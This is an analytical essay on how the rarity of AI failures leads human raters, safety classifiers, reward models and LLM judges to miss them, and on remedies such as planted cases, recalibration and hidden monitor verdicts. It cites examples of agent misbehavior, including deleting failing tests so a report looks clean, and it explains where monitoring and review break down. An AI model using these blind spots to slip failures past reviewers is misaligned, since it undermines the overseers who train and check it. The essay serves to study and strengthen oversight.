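Epping and colleagues drew seven answers at random for each photograph and took the majority answer. In most conditions, the majority made fewer errors than a typical student. But when only 10% of the cells were blasts, the majority missed slightly more blasts than a typical student did, and the miss rate grew as the number of voters rose from one to seven. When 90% were blasts, false alarms increased in the same way.

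Three voters are enough to show why. Let m be the chance that one voter misses a failure, and suppose the voters err independently. The majority misses it if all three do or if exactly two do:

majority miss rate = m³ + 3m²(1 − m)

A majority vote of three misses 22% of failures if each voter misses 30%, and 65% if each misses 60%. Voting increases misses when each voter misses more than 50%. The students missed 51%, so by the same reasoning a vote among seven of them should miss about 52%. Epping and colleagues also blame errors that voters share, but the formula shows that voting can increase misses even when errors are independent, as long as a typical voter misses more than half of the failures.

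An average miss rate can hide the harm that voting does. Suppose half of an AI model's failures are familiar and each reviewer misses 20% of those, while the other half are unfamiliar and each reviewer misses 80%. One reviewer misses 50% overall, and so does a majority of three. But the majority misses about 10% of the familiar failures and 90% of the unfamiliar ones, so voting has made the reviewers worse at catching the failures that most need a second opinion.

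A company could instead flag an item if any one of the three reviewers flags it. This rule gives the group a more lenient criterion. The reviewers would then miss 51% of the unfamiliar failures, but if each wrongly flags 2% of acceptable items, together they would wrongly flag nearly 6%. The rule requires no examples of the failure, but at least one reviewer must see something wrong.

### Changing the feedback but not the work

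The field experiment ran on DiagnosUs, the app that Wolfe used for his study of skin lesions. Epping and one coauthor work for Centaur Labs, the company behind the app. The 290 participants labeled blood cells in contests with prizes of up to $30. A third of the images were gold-standard images, on which participants received feedback and which determined the prizes. Participants received no feedback on the rest, which stood in for the unlabeled images a customer would want labeled. The researchers knew the right answers for these too, so they could count errors.

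Blasts made up 20% of the unlabeled images in every group and either 20% or 50% of the gold-standard items. Half of the groups answered yes or no, and the others gave the probability that the cell was a blast.

With 20% feedback, individuals missed about 35–40% of the blasts among the unlabeled images and wrongly flagged about 10–15% of the normal cells. With 50% feedback, misses fell and false alarms rose, which brought the two error rates much closer together. The unlabeled images did not change, and the share of blasts among all the images people saw, including the gold-standard items, rose only from 20% to 30%.

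The prizes, rather than a change in what people expected to see, could explain the result. Only answers on gold-standard images counted toward a prize, and nobody could tell which images those were before answering, so anyone who wanted to win should have judged every image by the criterion that suited the gold-standard ones. Companies that score raters on gold-standard items create the same incentive, so the method may well work for them too, but the experiment can't separate the effect of expectation from that of strategy.

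Epping and colleagues recommend keeping two sets of known cases. One set, for measuring how well people do, has the same base rate as the real work. The other, for giving feedback, has whatever base rate produces the best balance of errors. An AI company could do this with recorded failures. The raters would learn to expect failures of the recorded kinds, but nothing in the experiment suggests that they would get better at noticing other kinds.

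### Recalibrating people and crowds

A person's probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the cells to which she gives a 30% chance really are blasts. Epping and colleagues corrected poor calibration with a formula that works on log-odds, the logarithm of the odds:

ln[f/(1 − f)] = α × ln[p/(1 − p)] + β

Here p is the probability a person gave and f is the corrected probability. α spreads the probabilities out or squeezes them together, and β shifts them all up or down. The researchers chose the α and β that best fitted each person's gold-standard answers, then applied them to that person's other answers. For example, with α = 3 and β = 3, an answer of 35% becomes 76%, and 10% becomes 3%.

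They then averaged nine people's corrected answers for each image and, in one version, also recalibrated the averages. The table shows the results with 20% feedback, where an image counts as a blast if its probability is above 50%.

| Labels | Blasts missed | Normal cells flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One person, yes/no or probability | About 35–40% | About 10–15% |
| One person, recalibrated | About 58% | About 3% |
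| Nine people, yes/no | 28% | Below about 3% |
| Nine people, each recalibrated | About 55% | Below about 3% |
| Nine people, recalibrated individually and then together | About 9% | About 3% |

The second row looks like a failure, and Epping and colleagues warn that recalibrating individuals can overcorrect. The estimates are also unstable because someone who labeled the minimum of 200 images gave about 67 gold-standard answers, only about 13 of them about blasts.

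But recalibration may have worked as intended. The first row implies a d' of about 1.5. At a base rate of 20%, a person with that d' who wants only to be right as often as possible should miss about 58% of blasts and wrongly flag about 5% of normal cells, which is close to what happened. Even if her probabilities are well calibrated, a cut-off of 50% treats a miss as no worse than a false alarm. If a miss is nine times as bad, she should flag everything above 10%. A company that collects probabilities can choose this cut-off later, whereas a yes/no label already depends on the rater's own cut-off.

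The last row shows the effect of pooling people's answers. Suppose nine people each say 35%, well above the base rate of 20%. If their errors were independent, their combined evidence would justify a probability above 99%, but the average of their answers is still 35%. In one example dataset, about three quarters of the images with averages between 29% and 43% were blasts. The share was lower than 99% presumably because people made some of the same mistakes. Recalibrating raised the averages for many of these images above 50%.

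This step can't change how the images rank from least to most suspicious. For yes/no labels, it has the same effect as lowering the cut-off for the average, which is why it could remove so many misses at once. Together, the nine people had distinguished most blasts from normal cells, but using the 50% cut-off discarded that information.

Asking for probabilities also helped groups before any recalibration. Groups of nine missed far fewer blasts when their members gave probabilities than when they voted, though individuals missed about as many either way. If four people say 80% and five say 40%, the vote is five to four against a blast, but the average probability is 58%.

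Epping and colleagues also trained image classifiers on the different sets of labels and tested them on new images with known answers. With 20% feedback, classifiers trained on the yes/no labels missed 24% of blasts, compared with 28% in the labels themselves. Those trained on the fully recalibrated labels missed the fewest. The classifiers' probabilities were less well calibrated than their training labels, so a company would probably have to recalibrate the classifier as well.

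These results come from one task with two possible answers and only 300 different unlabeled cells. The base rate was also far higher than that of serious AI misbehavior, which makes a 3% false alarm rate look better than it would in AI review. If a process has a 9% miss rate and a 3% false alarm rate, 88% of its flags are correct at a base rate of 20%, but only about 3% are correct when one transcript in 1,000 contains a failure.

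Recalibration must also account for the base rate in the gold-standard set. A probability of 90% that is well calibrated when half the cases are failures corresponds to only about 0.9% when one in 1,000 is. Because α and β come from known cases, recalibration can also make a new kind of failure look even less likely. If reviewers see nothing odd in such a failure and give it a 10% chance, the numbers in the example above would reduce that to 3%. Lowering the cut-off helps only if at least some reviewers found the new failure slightly more suspicious than ordinary transcripts.

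### Bursts of practice and planted cases

Adding target cases also raises the base rate that people experience. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, note that a 2007 study by Jeremy Wolfe's team tried seven ways to reduce misses, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Only bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback worked, and these also increased false alarms.

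*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a design in which people searched 1,000 simulated bags without feedback, and 2% of the bags contained a target. At intervals they also searched a burst of 40 bags, half of them with a target, and got feedback on each one. There were ten bursts in all. With the bursts, people missed targets no more often at 2% prevalence than at 50%. Their sensitivity stayed about the same, so the bursts had shifted their criterion, but people had to search 400 extra bags for every 1,000 real ones. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people relied on the bursts to estimate how common targets were overall, because only the bursts gave feedback.

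Later studies found that bursts also improved the sensitivity of airport screeners and of cytologists, who look for cervical cancer in cell samples. It isn't clear how often an employer would have to repeat the bursts. Chen and Howe cite evidence that the effect fades within a few dozen images, though it lasted longer in Wolfe's skin-lesion study.

Planted cases scattered singly seem to work as well as bursts of them. In the first experiment of *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. Everyone also did a session with 50 extra displays that gave feedback, either in one burst or scattered among the others. Both raised the detection rate by a similar amount, and false alarms stayed below about 2%. People spent 3.0 seconds on displays without a target, up from 2.8.

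Eye tracking in a later experiment suggested that the planted cases helped by drawing people's eyes more often to letters that resembled the planted target, not by making them look at more letters or lower their criterion. This may be why the benefit depended on planting the same kind of target that people were searching for. Planted examples of deleted tests could similarly draw a human reviewer's attention away from an AI's unusual network request.

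Many countries already require planted cases in airport screening. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. If the screener finds it, the software displays a message saying it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results are too low must take more training. AI companies could insert recorded failures into a review queue, which would also let them measure how often reviewers catch each kind of failure.

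Planting cases takes reviewing time that a company could spend on a second reading. To compare the two, Chen and Howe ran a laboratory version of breast screening in which 4% of images contained a target. Under one system, two people read every image and a third settled disagreements, as in the Australian state of Victoria. Under the other, each image had one initial reader, and the time saved went to extra images that always contained a target. These raised the share of images with a target to 44%. Readers knew about the extra images and why they were there.

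When the targets were letters, planted cases probably increased both hits and false alarms, and the evidence for better sensitivity was weak. When the targets were blurry disks, which looked more like tumors, false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity did not improve. Chen and Howe had hoped to arrange a clinical trial but advised against one. Each experiment had only seven pairs of initial readers, mostly students with no medical training, so the results can't rule out a benefit for radiologists. Still, they suggest that planted cases will mainly produce false alarms when real failures closely resemble normal behavior.

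The evidence on double reading is mixed. The 2007 study found that when one person missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. But *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) reports that a later experiment found fewer misses with two readers. Pairs in the same room became more sensitive to targets, while pairs who read separately became less reluctant to report one. Two reviewers who discuss an odd transcript might likewise notice something that neither would have reported alone. They wouldn't need an example of the failure, although they could still talk each other into a harmless explanation.

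### Telling people they miss too much

An employer can also change what people believe about their own errors. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) tested this and other forms of encouragement on people with no medical training, most of whom searched for cancer in 500 mammograms, 4% of which showed it. After each block, the researchers gave some participants invented figures, telling them that they were missing about 40% of cancers when most people missed 20%.

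The table compares each group with a similar group that did not get the same treatment. Every group had 20 people, and the changes are in standard deviations.

| Treatment | Change in misses | Change in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated miss rate | Down 1.63 | Up 1.29 |
| Exaggerated rates for misses and false alarms | No reliable change | Up 1.03 |
| Signed pledge to search carefully, letter search | Down 0.79 | No reliable change |
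| Signed pledge to search carefully, mammograms | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Text about the medical importance of the task | Down 0.87 | No reliable change |

Reporting an exaggerated miss rate had the largest effect, but sensitivity did not change, so people had mostly become more willing to say "cancer". Feedback that made them look better than average had no effect. An AI company that lied to its reviewers this way would probably lose their trust once they found out, and the method would stop working. But it could honestly report a high miss rate on planted cases, which might have a similar effect.

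Using the text about medical importance takes fewer resources and is more honest. One group read that their work might help save lives, while the comparison group read neutral facts about screening. The first group's criterion became more lenient, apparently without more false alarms, but the study had so few people that it could have missed a modest increase. A similar message for AI reviewers could explain what a missed failure might lead to without giving examples of failures. It might help reviewers less if they already take their work seriously, and its effect would probably fade if they read it every day.

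### Help from computers

Computer aids mark suspicious places in an image, much as AI monitors flag parts of a transcript. In Kunar's experiments, 10% of the mammograms contained a cancer. The aid marked the right place in 60% of those mammograms, the wrong place in 20% and nothing in 20%. The participants, who were not medically trained, missed far fewer cancers when the aid was right than when it was wrong, and missed the most when it marked nothing. They seem to have relied too heavily on the aid.

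When the aid's marks appeared together with the mammogram, people missed 29% of cancers. When people gave their own answer before seeing the marks, they missed 21%, with no reliable difference in false alarms. The benefit came from cases in which the aid marked the wrong place. When the aid was right, the delay raised misses from 6% to 11%, perhaps because people stuck to their first answer. In another experiment, people could choose whether to see the marks. They chose to see them only 34% of the time and missed 32% of cancers.

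An AI company could copy this arrangement by hiding a monitor's verdict until the reviewer has recorded her own. This would give her a chance to notice something the monitor had misread. But the arrangement did not reliably help when the aid marked nothing, and a monitor is likely to mark nothing when it has not been trained to recognize a failure.

Better aids can improve sensitivity, whereas most of the other remedies mainly shift the criterion. In a Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026, radiologists with AI support found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without AI. There were no more false alarms with AI, so the gain was in sensitivity. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, although that difference could be due to chance. The trial is by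 far the strongest evidence for any remedy here, but developers had many confirmed examples of the disease.

### When people see only selected cases

Some AI systems handle the cases they can classify with high confidence and pass the rest to a person. This changes the base rate the person sees, often by a lot. In breast screening, for example, Wolfe notes that 5–10% of images look suspicious enough for more tests. If nearly all the cancers (about 0.5% of images) are among them, someone who reads only those images will see a cancer in roughly one of every 10 to 20.

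Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested three methods for deciding which cases to pass on. A system tends to be less sure about a class it has rarely seen in training, so it passes on a larger share of that class. In one dataset of chest X-rays, about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the systems passed on about 10% of all test images, they passed on 38% to 48% of those with a collapsed lung.

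Suppose 3% of all cases are positive and the system passes 45% of these to a human reviewer. If her queue holds a tenth of all cases, 13.5% of the cases in it are positive, more than four times the original rate. The other 55% of positive cases never reach a person. She learns little about those from reviewing her queue, and a company that looks only at her queue could easily think the system was working well.

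Pesenti and colleagues then tested how an uneven mix of images affects people's judgments. They asked 226 people to sort 150 photographs of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth, without feedback. Smooth galaxies made up 10%, 50% or 90% of the photographs. The result was the reverse of the low-prevalence effect. People classified 79% of smooth galaxies correctly when these were rare, 72% when the mix was even and 62% when they were common.

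The researchers suspect that people expected a more even mix. After a long run of the same answer, some may have switched because another "smooth" seemed unlikely, as students do on multiple-choice tests after several "B" answers in a row. In the lopsided groups, switches after longer runs were indeed more often wrong. The result also resembles prevalence-induced concept change.

A reviewer whose queue is mostly real failures might therefore start to pass some of them because she can't believe there are so many. Pesenti and colleagues propose telling people that their cases may not be an even mix. The company could also tell reviewers the approximate share of failures in the queue and update it when the filter changes, but only for kinds of failure it already knows about.

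### Methods that need no example of the failure

Most of these remedies require someone who already knows the right answer. Weatherford and colleagues make the same point about ID checks, noting that an employer who could give feedback on every decision would not need the screener. A company can use recorded cases for familiar kinds of failure, but it has no cases to plant, score or use for calibration if nobody has recognized that kind of failure yet.

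One alternative is to teach people what is safe. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* describes four experiments in which novice screeners learned 14 categories of permitted items rather than threats. They could then search simulated bags effectively by recognizing the harmless items and setting them aside. In principle, this training also works for weapons that no instructor has seen.

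Reviewers could learn the ordinary reasons an AI agent opens files, changes settings or contacts a server, and look more closely at any step without one. But harmless agent behavior is much harder to sort into 14 categories than the contents of hand luggage. An agent might also do harm through a series of steps that each look routine, whereas a gun in a bag is a separate object.

Changing the question may help too. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* summarizes a 2022 study in which people picked the item that looked most like the target instead of saying whether a target was present. The low-prevalence effect disappeared. At an airport, however, this method would have screeners pick out a suspicious object in every bag. The effect came back when other researchers added a second step, asking people whether the item they had picked was really a target.

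A company could give these two tasks to different people. Reviewers would mark the strangest step in each transcript, and a second group would compare the marked steps in pairs and choose the more worrying one. Neither group would have to decide whether anything was a failure, so they would be less likely to miss one because of a strict criterion. Investigators could then start with the highest-ranked steps. However, the people in the experiment knew what their target looked like, and nobody seems to have tested whether reviewers can pick out the strangest step without knowing what kind of failure to expect.

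## What reward models and safety classifiers learn from missed failures

Even if a company uses all of these remedies, its raters will miss some failures, and each miss enters the training data as a wrong label. The harm depends on how many wrong labels there are, and even more on whether they cluster on one kind of failure.

Researchers have measured only some of the steps by which rare failures could lead to a badly trained model. They have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, mostly in studies with images and faces, and Epping and colleagues showed that image classifiers trained on biased labels pick up the bias. The formulas below show what safety classifiers and reward models would learn if raters missed failures at given rates. Nobody has published those rates for raters at AI companies, so the idea that rarity makes these raters miss more failures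 is still a conjecture.

### Wrong labels in a classifier

Let η(x) be the true chance that a case like x is a failure. Let m(x) be the chance that a rater misses it if it is one, and f(x) the chance that she raises a false alarm if it isn't. Raters will then label this share of such cases "failure":

(1 − m)η + f(1 − η) = f + (1 − m − f)η

A classifier with enough data learns this share instead of η.

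If the miss rate m and the false-flag rate f are the same for every case and add up to less than 1, the share of cases that raters flag rises with η, the true chance of failure. The classifier then ranks cases in the right order, and a lower threshold corrects for the missed failures. Suppose raters miss 30% of failures and wrongly flag 2% of acceptable cases. The classifier outputs 36% for a case with a 50% chance of being a failure, so a threshold of 36% flags exactly the cases that a threshold of 50% would have flagged with perfect labels.

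Adjusting the threshold is harder when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. If it is 99 times as bad, the best threshold is 1% with perfect labels and about 2.7% with these labels. Harmless cases already score 2%, so the company needs a very accurate estimate of its raters' false-alarm rate.

Lowering the threshold works less well when raters miss some kinds of failure more than others. In the table, raters miss 20% of a familiar kind of failure and 90% of a new kind, and f is 2% throughout.

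| Case | True chance of failure | Share that raters label "failure" |
|---|---|---|
| Clear failure, familiar kind | 100% | 80% |
| Doubtful case, familiar kind | 15% | 14% |
| Clear failure, new kind | 100% | 10% |
| Ordinary case | 0% | 2% |

The classifier ranks a definite failure of the new kind below a case that is probably harmless. A threshold of 9% would catch the new kind, but it would also flag every familiar case with more than about a 9% chance of being a failure.

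A classifier with a 50% threshold learns roughly the majority label that raters gave to similar cases. If raters miss 30% of the clear failures of one kind, most of the labels are still right and the classifier can learn to catch all of those failures, but if they miss 60%, it learns to pass them all.

More labels from the same raters don't help, and can hurt. If the raters miss 60% of one kind of failure and the training data contain ten examples of it, there is a 17% chance that most of the ten are labeled correctly. With 100 examples that chance is about 2%, and with 1,000 it is practically zero.

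These calculations assume that the classifier can distinguish the new kind of failure from both ordinary behavior and familiar failures. If the new failures share features with familiar ones, the classifier may flag some that every rater missed.

### Testing against the same mistakes

A company may not notice any of this if it tests the classifier on labels from the same raters. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain real failures, and the raters miss 60 of them but raise no false alarms. The table shows how three classifiers score against the raters' labels.

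| Classifier | Real failures found | Accuracy on the raters' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the raters' labels | 40 of 100 | 100% |
| Passes everything | 0 of 100 | 99.6% |
| Makes no mistakes | 100 of 100 | 99.4% |

The perfect classifier ranks last because the 60 failures that only it found count as false alarms. A company that used this score to choose a classifier would pick one that misses most failures.

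Reviewers can correct some of these errors by checking cases where the classifier and the label disagree. *GLiGuard* (2026) inspected a sample of a safety classifier's apparent errors on five test sets and found that a substantial share came from reference labels that were ambiguous or arguably wrong. But this check misses any mistake the classifier has learned to copy from its raters, because the classifier and the label then agree. To find those mistakes, the company needs some test cases whose answers come from another source, such as failures it has planted itself.

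### Missed failures in a reward model

The Bradley–Terry model, the usual formula linking a reward model's scores to raters' choices, was given in the first section. The chance P that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Solving for that difference gives r(A) − r(B) = ln(P/(1 − P)), which a reward model will learn if it fits the comparisons.

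Suppose two answers are equally good except that one contains a failure. A rater who notices the failure prefers the other answer. If she misses it, which happens with probability m, she has no reason to prefer either and chooses at random. The acceptable answer therefore wins 1 − m/2 of the comparisons, and the learned gap is

ln((1 − m/2)/(m/2))

The developer then trains the main model to earn high scores, usually with a penalty equal to a coefficient λ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of the model's answers have moved from their earlier values. The known solution, given in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(r/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The odds of the failing answer against the acceptable one therefore shrink by a factor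 of e^(gap/λ).

The table shows the result for λ = 1 and a model that gave the failing answer 1% of the time before training. The first two miss rates are those of the radiologists in the laboratory and the clinic. The third is roughly the miss rate of a reviewer with a d' of 2 if 1% of cases are failures and the reviewer cares only about accuracy.

| Miss rate | Learned gap | Odds of the failing answer divided by | Failing answers after training |
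|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 2.75 | 15.7 | 0.06% |
| 30% | 1.73 | 5.7 | 0.18% |
| 90% | 0.20 | 1.2 | 0.82% |

After training, nearly three times as many failures remain at the clinical miss rate as at the laboratory rate. At a miss rate of 90%, training hardly reduces failures.

A smaller penalty makes training more effective, because the gap is divided by λ. With λ = 0.1, even a gap of 0.20 cuts the odds of the failing answer by a factor of about 7. But the smaller penalty also magnifies every other difference in score, including those caused by raters' mistakes.

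It may also be too optimistic to assume that raters choose at random when they miss a failure, because some failures make an answer look better. An agent that deletes a failing test can report that all tests pass, while an honest agent must report that one failed. Suppose raters miss 90% of such deletions and, when they miss one, prefer the agent with the clean report 80% of the time. The failing answer then wins 72% of the comparisons, and the gap is −0.94. With λ = 1, training raises the frequency of the failure from 1% to about 2.5%. With λ = 0.1, training raises it to about 99%.

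Which answer the reward model scores higher matters more here than the size of the gap, because strong training turns even a small preference into nearly constant behavior. If raters who miss the failure prefer the failing answer with probability q, the reward model scores that answer higher once raters miss more than 1/(2q) of the failures. For q = 80%, that threshold is 62.5%.

There is evidence that raters prefer some answers a developer would call unsafe. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) analyzed seven sets of human preferences. In data from LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, a refusal lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points after controlling for length. If that means a fall from 65.5% to 34.5%, a refusal's reward is about 0.64 lower than a rival answer's, and training with λ = 1 would cut the odds of refusing almost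 in half.

Those users hadn't missed anything, though, because they could see that the model had refused, and many of the refusals may have been needless. The result shows that preferences can favor less safe answers, but not that base rates caused this. Raters for HH-RLHF, a dataset collected by Anthropic, had the opposite preference, and an answer that complied with a violent or illegal request was 14 points less likely to win. When Movva and colleagues corrected the labels on the harmful LMArena examples, a reward model's safety score on a standard test rose by 37% with no loss in general performance.

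Movva and colleagues also point out that a comparison can only measure differences between the two answers in a pair. If both answers contain the failure, or neither does, the rater's choice provides no information about it. This is a serious problem for rare failures. If a model fails once in 10,000 answers, only about one random pair in 5,000 contains a failure, and the score the reward model gives that failure will depend mostly on what it has learned from other pairs.

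### Errors in real training data

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated how many labels are wrong in five public preference datasets. They used Cleanlab, a program that finds examples that are probably mislabeled.

| Dataset | Who labeled it | Estimated share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
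| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

Estimates of label error vary, and Wang and colleagues cite a typical range of 20% to 40%. Some of these apparent errors probably reflect unusual tastes. The SHP dataset comes from Reddit, where Movva and colleagues found that users favor slang and jokes, so a label that looks wrong may reflect what people there enjoyed.

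A low error rate in preference labels doesn't show that the preferred answers are safe. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), an AI filter judged the preferred answer unsafe in 82.2% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. The people and AI systems that labeled this dataset marked the safer of two answers, which may still be dangerous. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent the difference between "safer" and "safe", because adding the same number to both answers' scores doesn't change the predicted choice. A developer who treats "preferred" as "safe" will therefore train on thousands of unsafe examples even if every label is correct.

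Labels for safety classifiers have errors in both directions. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabeled prompts from WildGuardMix, a large collection of safe and harmful requests. They kept 72.5% of the original labels, changed 15.2% from safe to harmful, and changed 12.3% from harmful to safe. Changes from safe to harmful were more common among prompts written to disguise their purpose (18.7%) than among the rest (7.0%). The researchers suggest that the disguises fooled automated labelers more than people.

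In data on AI agents, failures seem to be put in the wrong category much more often than they are missed. *ATBench* is a collection of agent transcripts, each with a verdict of safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, labels for the source of the risk, the type of failure and the harm. *ATBench* (2026) reports that five researchers checked the whole collection after automatic filtering. They changed only five verdicts but made 165 corrections to the other labels, across 129 unsafe transcripts. Such labeling errors would hardly affect a classifier that only has to block unsafe actions. They matter more if the category decides who investigates a case, as it did with Facebook's reports of live video.

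Some raters tend to err toward leniency. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, measured how consistently each person scored the harmfulness of prompts with similar meanings, on a scale from 0 to 100. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half, and removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts.

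If the errors were purely random, both halves should have had about the same average. But part of the difference could come from the rating scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 can't be very inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether a reward model trained without the inconsistent raters would be better.

These datasets show that wrong labels are common and often one-sided, as the formulas require. But they don't establish that the rarity of failures caused the wrong labels, because none of them allows a comparison of the same items at two base rates.

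### Training methods that tolerate errors

Researchers have developed many ways to train on unreliable labels. The simplest ones assume that errors strike at random. Several of them modify direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the main model on comparisons without building a separate reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes robust DPO, which assumes that every label has the same known chance ε of being reversed. If L is the usual training loss for a label and L′ is the loss for the opposite label, robust DPO uses

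((1 − ε)L − εL′)/(1 − 2ε)

On average, this cancels the effect of the reversed labels. At ε = 50%, the denominator is zero, because the labels then contain no information.

A single value of ε barely corrects for a failure that raters miss unusually often. Suppose raters reverse 10% of labels overall but 45% on pairs with one rare failure, as they would if they missed 90% of these failures and chose at random when they did. Setting ε = 10% in the formula raises the learned gap for the rare failure only from 0.20 to 0.25. The failure is too rare to affect the overall error rate, so the developer has no reason to choose a larger ε.

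Wang and colleagues' method also uses a single error rate in its theory, but it needs only an upper limit on that rate. Ordinary training gives the most weight to pairs where the model's prediction strongly contradicts the label, while their method almost ignores these pairs on the assumption that the label is probably wrong. In their proof, the method finds the right answer if the true error rate is below 50% and no higher than the limit the developer assumed.

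This result is more hopeful when applied to one kind of failure at a time. Raters who choose at random after a miss pick the failing answer at most half the time, however many failures they miss, so the method could still learn the right order. It would learn slowly, because at an assumed error rate of 45%, the strongest push any one pair can give is about 5% of the maximum in ordinary training.

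If raters prefer the failing answer 72% of the time, however, the same mathematics makes the labels from the few raters who noticed the failure look wrong. Wang and colleagues' method would ignore those labels and push the scores further in the wrong direction than ordinary training does.

Tests with one-sided errors give some reason for caution. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reversed labels in a way that favored shorter answers. When it reversed 20% or more, Dr.DPO, a method designed to resist wrong labels, did worse than plain DPO. A new method that gives less weight to fragile preferences, without modeling the errors, held up better. The wrong labels in this test did not come from missed failures, but they at least erred in a consistent direction.

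Other tests simulate errors that don't resemble missed failures. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates raters who err mainly when two options are nearly tied, and describes this as more realistic than random errors. That is reasonable for matters of taste, but in a missed failure, one answer is much worse and the rater doesn't notice.

Newer methods let the chance of an error vary from case to case. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate chance of reversal for each pair. But it attributes errors to outside causes, such as distraction or tampering, that corrupt a choice the rater would otherwise have got right. This explanation doesn't fit a rater who never saw the failure and so had no correct choice to corrupt.

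Pan and colleagues also don't assume that errors are uniform. Their method finds answers that are similar in meaning and discards a fixed share of examples, those whose labels fit the rest worst. This should work well if most raters judge similar answers correctly. But if 90% of raters missed a new kind of failure, the correct labels would be the ones that fit worst, and the method might discard them.

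Audits of finished datasets probably have the same weakness. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) describes an audit that needs only a trained model and its labeled examples. It checks 5,000 examples in under half a minute, and 93% of the labels it counts as wrong really are. The audit works because training fits the patterns many examples share before it fits the exceptions, so a wrong label on a familiar case stands out. If nearly every rater gave the same wrong label to a new kind of failure, the model would learn that label as a shared pattern, and the audit would probably miss it.

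This last weakness is inferred from how the methods work, because none of these tests measured what happens when raters overlook most examples of one rare failure.

### Automated judges

Companies also use language models to judge safety. A model that judges each case separately isn't influenced by a run of acceptable cases, so it should avoid the low-prevalence effect. If it learned from human labels, it may still miss the same kinds of failures the raters missed. Its training can also build in fixed assumptions.

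*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested such expectations in 13 judges by giving them altered definitions of safety. Under one of them, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. On one set of prompts in four languages, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts, but they changed about 5%. Removing the standard definition made almost no difference to their accuracy, which suggests that they had been applying what they learned in training even when they had the definition.

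Most of the judges correctly applied an absurd rule under which only ball sports were unsafe, so they weren't simply bad at following instructions. When the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the numbers 1 and 2, the judges followed the altered definitions more than twice as well. The judges also changed their verdicts more often when a prompt contained rare words. On 194 prompts with slang or events from after July 2024, explaining the new terms raised the judges' average score by about 10%.

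These expectations concern what counts as unsafe, not how often unsafe cases occur, so they aren't base-rate bias. The result could still resemble misfiling. A judge may accept a company's description of a new failure if training didn't teach it whether that behavior is safe, but ignore the description if it has learned to treat the behavior as normal. Neutral category names might help, but Alloula and colleagues warn that a judge that adapts more easily is also easier to mislead.

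High accuracy can hide an automated judge's misses, just as it can hide a person's. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) used two language models to grade 1,250 prompts and their answers for four kinds of harm, which gave 5,000 decisions on prompts and 5,000 on answers. Human labelers found harm in only 146 of the 5,000 cases involving answers.

| Grader | Harmful prompts found | Harmful answers found | Accuracy on answers |
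|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 86% | 32% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 48% | 93.4% |

A grader that called every answer safe would have been right 97.1% of the time, more often than either model.

This looks partly like the low-prevalence effect, because harm was rarer in the answers (3% of decisions) than in the prompts (17%). But DeepSeek's d' also fell, from about 2.7 for prompts to 1.7 for answers, which a shift in criterion alone can't explain, so the answers seem to have been harder to judge too. Many of GPT-5's errors involved educational or explanatory text, or alarming words in a harmless context. Adding examples from the same data to the graders' instructions did not solve the problem.

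A model's own earlier decisions can also mislead it. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 models that had to approve or refuse a series of requests. After correctly approving one request, the models were more likely to approve a similar one that the rules forbade. In the worst-affected model, the share of sessions without a violation fell from 94.5% to 47.1%. In three models the drop was under four percentage points, and in two of those it could be due to chance.

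Frequency had little to do with this effect, although it looks like what a human reviewer does when she files a new case under a familiar heading. One approval was enough to cause it, and three more added little. The similarity between the two requests mattered more, and the effect mostly disappeared when the researchers wrote each item's status next to it. A company that uses models as reviewers might therefore do better to show them each case without the previous decisions.

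Almost no research covers how models react to rarity itself. Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, had three small models call a software tool that failed at rates from 20% down to 0.01%. When the models had to explain each failure immediately, their explanations were longest when the tool failed 5% of the time and only somewhat shorter at the lowest rates. The models didn't have to judge whether anything had gone wrong, so the study didn't test whether they would miss more failures when failures were rarer.

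### Collecting the rare violations

If more labels of the same kind don't help, a company can look for examples of the failures missing from its data. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this in *StepSafe* for a monitor that decides before each step whether an agent should continue, ask the user or stop. They had language models invent tasks aimed at the types of violation that were rare or absent in the existing data, and at the types the monitor most often got wrong during training.

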